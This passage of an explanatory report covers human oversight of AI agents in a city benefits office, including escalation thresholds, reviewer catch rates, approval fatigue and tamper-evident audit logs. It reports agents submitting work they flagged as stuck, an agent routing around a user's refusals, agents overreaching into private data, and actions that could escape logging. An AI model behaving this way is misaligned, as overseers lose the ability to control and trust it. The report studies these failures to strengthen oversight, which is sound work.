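If reviewers catch half of the errors, the escalation threshold is 1 − 5/250 = 98%. The city should then escalate fewer claims, because each review is less likely to correct an error. If the same reviewers also wrongly changed 1% of the correct decisions they saw, the threshold would fall to about 96%.

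The result is reliable only if the estimate of the loss is accurate. If the city counts its own administrative costs but not the cleaner's late fees or eviction, the formula will lead to too few reviews.

Reviewing a claim also causes more delay when reviewers are busy, because other claims have to wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share one person's limited attention. An agent that has finished its other work but still lacks a fact can search again or ask. Its best policy depends on two thresholds for the number of failed searches. An agent with other work to do in the meantime may do better to ask sooner, presumably because it loses less time by waiting, but asking sooner also takes up more of the person's attention.

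### Calibration and the share of cases to automate

Chow's rule requires calibrated confidence, meaning that about 99% of decisions made with 99% confidence are right. If the eligibility agent reports 99% confidence but is right only 95% of the time, each automatic decision has an expected loss of €25 instead of €5. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best results when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each type of decision.

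A score can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. VeriWeave Govern uses a score to judge whether a document is trustworthy. In tests on synthetic data, the score separated good documents from bad ones very well, but its values were off by about 23 percentage points on average. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore use it only to accept or reject documents and don't treat it as a probability.

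The city does not need an accurate probability for every claim. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. The city could have caseworkers check 1,000 claims that the agent rated close to 99%. If they found 10 errors, the true error rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%.

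It is less clear whether language models can supply usable confidence scores. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that a weaker model track its own chance of success and hand over to a stronger one when that is worthwhile. The method failed in simulation when the model's estimates were poorly calibrated, and the paper leaves open whether current models' signals are good enough. Most of the paper's evidence comes from that simulation, which its author designed.

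Raising the threshold reduces errors but also reduces the share of cases the city can automate. Suppose that of 1,000 claims, the agent is right on 99.8% of 700 easy ones, 97% of 200 harder ones and 80% of 100 difficult ones. With the costs above, the totals are:

| Claims that people review | Share automated | Errors in automated decisions | Total cost if reviewers catch every error | Total cost if they catch half |
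|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27.4 | €13,700 | €13,700 |
| Difficult | 90% | 7.4 | €4,200 | €9,200 |
| Difficult and harder | 70% | 1.4 | €2,200 | €8,700 |
| All | 0% | 0 | €5,000 | €11,850 |

Reviewing 300 claims costs the least in both cases. But with weaker reviewers, most of the remaining cost comes from errors they look at and miss, so better reviewing would help more than changing the threshold again.

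### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats reviewers as equally good at every kind of case. Suppose the eligibility agent is right on 90% of both handwritten letters and overtime calculations, while caseworkers are right on 98% of the letters but only 85% of the calculations. A confidence threshold would treat the two groups alike, although handing cases to a caseworker would improve accuracy only for the letters.

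*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) describes an approach called learning to defer. Developers train the model on past human decisions as well as correct answers, so that it learns to hand over the cases where people are likely to do better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats "defer" as one more answer the model can choose. Its training objective leads to the best division of work between model and person, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible model.

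The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes training the predictor and the rejection rule together from training them one after the other. Training them one after the other lets an organisation use a standard model, which matters if the city buys its agent from a vendor. Learning to defer also needs cases for which the city knows both the caseworker's decision and the right answer. Those records go out of date when experienced staff leave, or when the system changes which cases people see.

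### The MASAI trial of mammogram reading

The best evidence that software can direct human attention well comes from breast screening. In Sweden's programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could choose which mammograms need a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

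*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared rates of interval cancer, meaning cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for AI support being no worse, which allowed a rate up to 20% higher. The result does not establish the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, because the interval includes 1.

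Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader and that reading work fell by 44.3%. This reduction is consistent with the design, under which 100 examinations would need about 110 readings instead of 200.

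Extra follow-up work could cancel out such savings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if the share of women called back for more tests rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra work would exceed what a programme saves by replacing one of the two readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in MASAI's interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. The city should likewise include phone calls and requests for documents in its review cost.

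At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so the trial does not show that software can safely decide cases alone. It also cannot separate the benefit of the routing from the benefit of the AI's help with detection. Hospitals eventually learn about most missed cancers, but a benefits office may never learn about a wrong refusal unless the claimant appeals.

### Whether agents ask when they should

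An AI agent that decides for itself when to ask for help has to notice when it lacks information it needs. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed information or added ambiguities and contradictions. Each task had three to five such gaps, most of which became apparent only after the agent started work. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about a real gap.

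The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps it asked about:

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Gaps found | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
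| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The fall in solved tasks is especially steep because the test requires an agent to resolve every gap. If a task has four independent gaps and an agent has a 61% chance of finding each, it will find all four in one attempt only about 14% of the time. The share of gaps found is therefore a better guide to how often agents ask. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions and penalizing irrelevant ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the field it had not trained on.

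When they failed, the GPT models mostly carried on with wrong assumptions, while Claude often identified a problem but did not act on it. In 45% of one category of its failures, Claude wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. An uncertainty trigger in the surrounding software might have caught some of those cases, but it could not help when an agent showed no uncertainty.

An agent that has every fact it needs may still have to ask for permission, so DelegationBench separates four responses: act, ask for permission, ask for a fact and refuse. Pochampally gave ten models 156 short scenarios, most of them in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether the user could undo the action. In 48 of these scenarios, the models first judged a proposed action and later had to carry out the task with tools. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging, and Gemini 3.5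 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

The second setting also did not show the proposed action or mention permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Whatever the cause, a vendor's questionnaire about when its agent would ask gives the city little evidence of when the agent will ask. Written rules worked much better. Three of the models followed explicit policies with 97% to 100% accuracy, and their only errors were six unnecessary questions.

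High agreement with people's judgement can be misleading too. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule based on about 30 words and phrases. It agreed with three student annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The city could test its own agents with similar pairs, such as two claims that are identical except that one cancellation takes effect immediately and the other after a week.

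### When coding agents pause and users interrupt

Data from real use is less discouraging, though it cannot show whether agents ask at the right moments. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 500,000 Claude Code sessions and about a million tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

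The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and it stopped to get approval for an action only 11% of the time. Users mainly interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32% of interruptions) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%).

New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users could have interrupted more because they learned to step in sooner or because they let more go wrong, and these figures don't distinguish between the two.

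Only 0.8% of the customers' tool calls appeared irreversible. If that figure is right, a rule that escalated every irreversible action would interrupt about one call in 125, which many organisations could handle. However, Claude itself classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. The share of irreversible calls would be much higher for an agent that mainly sends payments and letters.

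### Testing rules that deny, review or allow

Because agents follow explicit rules better than they judge ambiguous cases, it makes sense to keep the most important triggers in ordinary software. VeriWeave Govern denies any proposed action that a rule prohibits, even if another rule would allow it. Otherwise, it sends the action to a person if a rule requires review, required evidence is missing or no rule covers the action. It allows all other actions.

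Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested this on 60,000 generated cases. The system gave the expected result in 98.9% of them and never allowed an action that it should have reviewed or denied. The answer key followed the same logic as the system, so the score is mainly evidence that the software applies its rules correctly. Switching off individual parts was more informative. The system wrongly allowed 28.7% of cases without the evidence check and 12.8% without the rule that sends unknown actions to review.

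A second test compared VeriWeave Govern with human judgement. Two people independently assessed 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law, a third of them from public administration, without seeing the system's answers. They agreed on every case, allowing 80, sending 20 for review and denying 50. The system matched them in 80% of cases. All 30 of its errors were unnecessary reviews of actions that both people would have allowed, and these made up 60% of its review queue.

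Two general-purpose rule engines with equivalent rules also made 30 errors of this kind, which suggests that the strict rules caused them. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched the human answers in 97.3% of cases. It made one unnecessary escalation and sent to review three cases that the people would have denied. Neither system wrongly allowed any of the 70 cases that called for review or denial, but with so few cases the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 4%. Nobody outside the developers' team has reported a test of VeriWeave Govern on real work.

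At €5 each, the 30 unnecessary reviews would cost €150, much less than the €500 cost of one wrongful cancellation. They would do more harm if caseworkers got used to approving without looking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts, a rate so high that the company suspects many users were approving by reflex.

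## What human reviewers catch and how much they can handle

Escalating the cleaner's claim helps only if the caseworker who opens it notices that the wage is wrong. If the caseworker approves the cancellation after a glance, the cleaner is no better off, and the city's records will now show that a person checked the decision.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

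| Condition | What it requires | How a caseworker could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it | The "reject" button works only after the bank has cancelled the transfer |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the case and about what would help | The screen shows €3,900 but not the payslip |
| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action, carry it out and keep their attention on the task | This is the day's thirtieth near-identical claim |
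| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | The manager rewards caseworkers for closing claims quickly |

Power, access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A caseworker who never saw the payslip would therefore not be responsible for missing the error, regardless of the approval record.

A measure that supports one condition can weaken another. If caseworkers had to write a report whenever they overruled the agent, they might check claims more carefully, but they might also avoid overruling it. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much is enough. The city can use their conditions to identify that a payslip is missing from the screen, but not to determine whether caseworkers catch 20% of errors or 80%.

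### Automation bias and harmful overrides

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the system raised no alert, and commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Approving the cleaner's cancellation with the payslip in view would be a commission error.

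The bias is partly reasonable. If the eligibility agent is nearly always right, a busy caseworker has good reason to focus on other things. When nothing bad happens for a long time, this can turn into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people can therefore make worse decisions with a more accurate AI. Suppose one agent makes 10 errors in 100 claims and alert caseworkers catch 6, leaving 4. If a better agent makes only 5 errors in 100 claims, but caseworkers relax and catch one in ten, an average of 4.5 remain.

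The obvious remedies for automation bias have a poor record. Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

People also overrule systems in harmful ways. In several US jurisdictions, judges often detained defendants whom a risk-scoring tool had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A high override rate therefore does not prove that oversight is good.

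### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory AI advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed addition and play a loan repayment game, and used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models used neither characteristic.

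Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a fair model, and some had advice from a generic model. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers warned those advised by a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic models as readily as others followed the fair ones, despite the warning. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans on average. The fair models removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans, while the generic models led participants to favour men instead of women.

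The advice had this effect even though participants followed it only weakly. When the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, rather than automation bias. The more useful finding for the city is that an AI's bias can still influence reviewers who reject much of its advice.

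Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair models to suit their own preferences. However, those preferences influenced choices about as much with either kind of AI as without AI. The professionals seem to have already had these biases, and there is little sign that the AI made it easier to act on them.

In interviews, 13 of the participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Benefits caseworkers rarely get such feedback unless a claimant appeals.

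### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one request after another gradually stop paying close attention, which Anthropic and others call approval fatigue. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code does not prove fatigue, since most requests are probably safe. To find out what users miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

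Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of them early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to justify making its classifier the default. Still, these concerns don't easily explain such a large gap. Users seem to engage more with larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of requests for a single action, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

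For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Still, 76.6% said they paid closer attention to risky requests, in which an agent asked to write, delete or gain more privileges.

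These accounts are self-reported and probably flattering. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns from past approvals, because a run of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference. They also found that a refusal can be unclear. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. A caseworker's screen should therefore distinguish "do not cancel this transfer today" from "do not cancel this benefit by any route".

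The content of approval requests matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports partly to user review. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

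Reviewers did much better in another experiment, possibly because the requests were clearer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. Participants who reviewed each action individually, from a plain-language description, blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. Some of the actions they missed were debatable as overreach. Nearly all of these participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and when that action is excluded, they blocked about 68%.

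A second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that these rules referred to them. Receiving fewer requests did not make people more careful here, though a session of about 11 minutes may be too short to show much fatigue.

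### Green's critique of oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some stress that staff may use discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human input. None requires agencies to test, before using an algorithm, whether people can oversee it.

Green argues that policies requiring human review have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems, because promising human review makes a system seem safe enough to adopt and gives managers somebody else to blame.

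After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet police leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, the city could blame the caseworker who approved the cleaner's cancellation, although the intake agent misread the payslip and managers decided how many claims each caseworker must review.

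In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it cannot change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it raises all the concerns that led the court to insist on discretion.

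Green would set conditions on human oversight rather than simply remove the human. An agency should first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body should then approve the plan. Green suggests testing oversight with laypeople, then with practitioners, and monitoring it in use.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Reviewing these is harder than checking a wage against a payslip because the reviewer has no correct answer to look up. Green also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Since some oversight works, the critique is strongest as an argument that an agency should have to show that its own does, rather than assume it.

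Walter (2023) would use human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the given case. A commentary in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to require tests of oversight. It described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The main difficulty is the resources that testing can require. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) compares checklists, which are simple but may not work, with experiments, which are resource-intensive because people oversee AI in so many different settings.

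Another response is to redesign the reviewer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies theories of work design, on the view that overseers are more likely to do their work well if they find it meaningful and have mastered it. A simpler change is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's. Green and Sterz et al. both cite evidence that this can help, although people like such systems less. The city could have caseworkers enter the amount and pay period from the payslip before the software shows the agent's figure, so that they couldn't approve the figure without reading the payslip.

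### Signal detection

A catch rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who rejects every case catches every error. Signal detection theory has separate measures for how well reviewers tell wrong cases from sound ones and how readily they reject cases. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) both apply the theory to AI oversight.

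In the theory, each case gives the reviewer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong cases tend to look more suspicious than sound ones, but the two overlap. The reviewer rejects any case that looks more suspicious than a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average wrong case and the average sound one:

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong cases rejected) − *z*(share of sound cases rejected)

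Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If caseworkers catch 60% of planted errors and reject 10% of sound claims, their sensitivity is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53, compared with 0 for guessing.

The same caseworkers can get very different results by moving their cut-off. The table assumes 1,000 claims, of which 1% are wrong, and a sensitivity of 1.53 throughout:

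| Cut-off | Wrong claims rejected | Sound claims rejected | Caught, of 10 | Wrongly rejected, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 21% | 1% | 2 | 10 |
| Middle | 60% | 10% | 6 | 99 |
| Strict | 90% | 40% | 9 | 396 |

With the middle cut-off, only 6 of 105 rejections are correct. If each rejection reversed the agent's decision, wrong decisions would rise from 10 to 103. A rejection should therefore lead to a closer check, such as a call to the employer, before anyone changes the decision.

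Good escalation triggers ease this problem by sending reviewers cases that are more likely to be wrong. If 20% of 1,000 escalated claims were wrong, the same reviewers would catch 120 errors and wrongly reject 80 sound claims.

An instruction to "be more careful" may only move caseworkers towards the strict cut-off, whereas better evidence raises their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell errors from sound claims. At a sensitivity of 2.5, they would catch about 89% of errors while rejecting only 10% of sound claims. Yan's participants who approved each action had a sensitivity of roughly 1.8, calculated from the group's averages. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its testers rejected, so their sensitivity cannot be calculated. They may have been unable to recognise the danger, or may have been approving almost everything.

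### Seeded tests of reviewers

Airports have long used seeded tests on the staff who screen baggage. Software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. When the screener flags the bag or lets it pass, a message reveals that the threat was fictional. Supervisors can then calculate each screener's catch rate, and screeners get practice with objects they might otherwise never see at work. Screeners can learn to recognise the inserted pictures, though, which weakens the test.

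The city could test its caseworkers with the same kind of altered past claims it uses to test its agents. The errors should vary, because a caseworker who knows that every error involves a pay period will check little else. Testers also need sound claims with known answers, since *d′* depends on both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

Small tests measure the catch rate imprecisely. If caseworkers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, it narrows to about 50% to 70%. Planting five errors a day would reach 100 in 20 working days, and spreading them over the day would show whether caseworkers catch fewer in the late afternoon.

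Staff should know that some claims are tests, but not which ones. If managers punish every miss, caseworkers can protect themselves by rejecting more claims, including valid ones, which raises their catch rate without making them better at spotting errors. Managers would do better to check first whether the screen or the workload contributed to the miss.

The city also has to combine this result with the escalation trigger's performance. If 95% of wrong refusals reach a caseworker and caseworkers catch 60% of those, the city stops only 57% of all wrong refusals before they take effect. It can check that figure directly with a drill of the whole system.

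### How many cases reviewers can handle

Reviewers also need enough time. Suppose the city's agents handle 2,000 cases a day and escalate 5% of them. Each review takes 10 minutes, and each of three caseworkers has six hours a day for reviews:

Cases to review: 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 a day

Capacity: 3 × 360 / 10 = 108 a day

The team has just enough capacity for this work. If escalations rise to 6%, 120 cases arrive each day and the backlog grows by 12. After 27 working days it reaches 324 cases, which is three days of work for the whole team. If caseworkers have three days to answer, as in the earlier example, new claims will then start to miss the deadline and receive the city's chosen default.

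Even at 5%, the number of escalations varies from day to day. If cases are independent, escalations will exceed the team's daily capacity of 108 on roughly one day in five. When one caseworker is ill, capacity falls to 72 and, on an average day, 28 cases are left over. With room for only eight extra cases a day, the team then needs about four days to catch up.

Improvements to reviewing also use this capacity. Five planted errors a day would take five of the eight spare places, and adding matching sound claims would take more. If caseworkers read the payslip before seeing the agent's figure and each review takes 12 minutes, the team can handle only 90 cases a day, and the backlog grows by 10 a day even at 5%.

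At 6%, the city could hire a fourth caseworker, which would raise capacity to 144. It could also narrow its triggers and accept that some errors will go through unreviewed. If it does neither, caseworkers will probably spend less time on each claim. At nine minutes each instead of ten, three caseworkers can clear all 120 cases, and there will be no visible backlog. The city could tell whether they saved that minute by no longer checking the payslip only by measuring how many planted errors they catch.

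## Traceability and the reconstruction of decisions

If a wrong refusal gets past both the escalation trigger and the caseworker, the city has to work out how it happened. The cleaner might complain in March about a refusal in January. By then the income rules may have changed and the caseworker will hardly remember one claim among hundreds, so the investigators depend on what the software saved at the time of the refusal.

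### What the trace of one decision contains

A complete trace holds everything that could have changed the outcome, along with the outcome itself. For the cleaner's claim, with invented details, it might look like this:

| Element | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The application form and an image of the payslip, which shows "€900" and "monthly" |
| Model and prompt | Intake model 4.2, prompt 17, tool descriptions 9 |
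| Retrieved documents | The income rules in force on 12 January and last year's claim |
| Tool calls and results | The intake agent sends "900, weekly" to a converter, which returns 900 × 52 / 12 = 3,900 |
| Permissions | Under access policy 6, the payments agent may cancel a transfer once a caseworker approves |
| Approvals | Caseworker 31 approves after nine seconds, on a screen that shows €3,900 but not the payslip |
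| Overrides | None |
| Final effect | The bank confirms the cancellation at 14:07 |

An investigator could find the mistake in minutes, because the payslip is marked "monthly" and the agent sent "weekly" to the converter. If the approval entry didn't include the details of the screen, it would look as though caseworker 31 had seen the evidence and ignored it.

Version numbers are easy to leave out of a record. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a commercial system that authorises and records agents' actions. It follows one action, an email from a support agent, through the system and acknowledges that the record lacks the model, the tool descriptions and the versions of the software the agent depended on. A tool description is the text a model reads when it decides which tool to call, so editing it can change what the agent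 does without any change to the code. Rules need version numbers too, because an entry such as "permitted under the cancellation policy" doesn't show which version of the policy applied.

The software should also write "none" in the approval field when nobody approved the cancellation, because an empty field could also mean that the approval screen failed to save its entry. The trace needs the bank's reply too, because the agent's own log shows only that it asked the bank to cancel the transfer.

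Suppose the intake agent saved only its finished file, with the line "Income: €3,900 a month. Source: payslip." Every later entry is complete, but at least four explanations fit the record. The cleaner may have uploaded the wrong payslip, the agent may have misread the right one, the converter may have assumed weekly pay by default, or an employee may have edited the file afterwards. The city would have to respond differently to each. A wrong upload affects one claim, but if the agent misread the payslip, other tenants have probably lost money too.

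### Kroll's account and the PROV model

In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll (2021) argues that, besides logging what a system did, an organisation must be able to establish how it created the system and for what purpose, in a way that explains why the system behaves as it does. Kroll compared how policy documents from around the world describe traceability, derived software requirements from them, and found gaps between those requirements and the available tools.

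For the city, this means recording who decided to send files straight from the intake agent to the eligibility agent, and which test results they had seen. If the tests contained only monthly payslips, that omission is part of how the cleaner came to be refused. Logging software does not capture this history, so the city has to keep the test reports, contracts and meeting minutes and link them to the version of the agent they concern.

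Official definitions of traceability also cover more than logging. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes one in which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing", and a principle from the US standards agency NIST that an action should be traceable to the entity on whose behalf it happens. The paper argues that the traced record cannot settle whether an organisation has met these requirements. A trace can link access policy 6 to the cleaner's refusal, but people still have to judge whether the policy was reasonable.

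PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a standard way to write such links down. It has three basic types of element. Entities are things such as documents and data records. Activities happen over time, and use or produce entities. An agent in PROV bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person or an organisation as well as software. The cleaner's case alternates between entities and activities:

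payslip → *extraction* → income record → *assessment* → refusal → *cancellation* → cancelled transfer

In PROV, each link points backwards in time. The income record "was generated by" the extraction, which "used" the payslip. The extraction "was associated with" the intake agent, which "acted on behalf of" the customer service department. That association can also include the plan the agent followed, which here is prompt 17.

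The monitoring spans described earlier form a tree of operations, where each operation has one parent. PROV instead records which information each result came from, so it can link one refusal to a payslip, a rule and last year's claim. Investigators can also follow these links forwards. Once they know prompt 17 causes misreadings, they can find every income record an agent produced with it and every refusal that relied on one of those records. Without the links, the city would have to recheck all claims from the period.

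PROV is only a vocabulary. It does not require anyone to save the payslip, and it represents a mistaken extraction in the same way as a correct one.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A trace is weak evidence if the people under investigation can edit it. A cryptographic hash makes edits detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a number of fixed length, and changing a single character produces a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

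In a hash chain, the hash of each record includes the hash of the record before it:

hash of record *n* = H(contents of record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

If an employee changes "weekly" to "monthly" in record 500, its hash no longer matches the one that went into record 501. To hide the edit, the employee would have to recalculate record 501 and every record after it. A laptop can do this for a million records in seconds, so the chain offers little protection unless somebody outside the city's control holds a later hash. If the audit office receives the newest hash every evening, nobody can alter yesterday's records without producing a mismatch.

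Digital signatures make the records harder still to forge, because a forger also needs the signing key. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, a separate key-management service holds the key, and customers can export the records and check them with an independent tool. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the history and sign it again. Anyone with an earlier export could then show that the records had changed.

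A chain is a clumsy way to prove that a particular record exists. To check the cleaner's refusal, an auditor who holds only the newest hash would need the hashes of all later records, possibly a million of them. A Merkle tree shortens the proof. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Each round halves the number of hashes, so a million records need 20 rounds (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

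To prove that the cleaner's record is in the tree, the city supplies the record and the neighbouring hash from each round. The auditor combines the record's hash with the first neighbouring hash, the result with the second, and so on. If the last result equals the root that the audit office already holds, the record was in the tree when the city sent the root. The proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and does not reveal anyone else's claim. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof.

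Sealing records takes time. If the payments agent had to wait for a signature before every action, requests would back up, because each signature depends on the previous record. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a faster arrangement in which the agent may proceed once the record is safely in a queue, and the signature follows shortly afterwards. They point out that this is a security decision, because somebody could alter the record before it is signed without leaving evidence.

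The checking software can fail too. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while its status read "ready". The city could run a seeded test by altering one record in a copy of the log and confirming that the verifier reports the change.

### What a sealed record cannot prove

Hashes and signatures show that a record has not changed since the software sealed it, but not that it was true at that moment. The figure of €3,900 would pass every check, as would an approval that caseworker 31 gave without looking.

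They also do not show that the record is complete. If the payments agent cancels a transfer through a route that writes no record, the chain will show no gap. A set of valid records may also be only part of the log. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore argue that an export must state which period it covers and must count as incomplete whenever the software cannot determine whether it is complete, which their own system had previously got wrong.

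The city can check that its traces are complete only by comparing them with a record that its agents do not write, such as the bank's statement. If the bank lists 412 cancellations in a month and the city has traces for 409, three cancellations left no trace, and investigators know which ones to look for. For letters, the city could use the printing company's invoice. If the intake agent drops an application without leaving a trace, the only comparable record may be the receipt the claimant received on submitting it.

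### Replay and its limits

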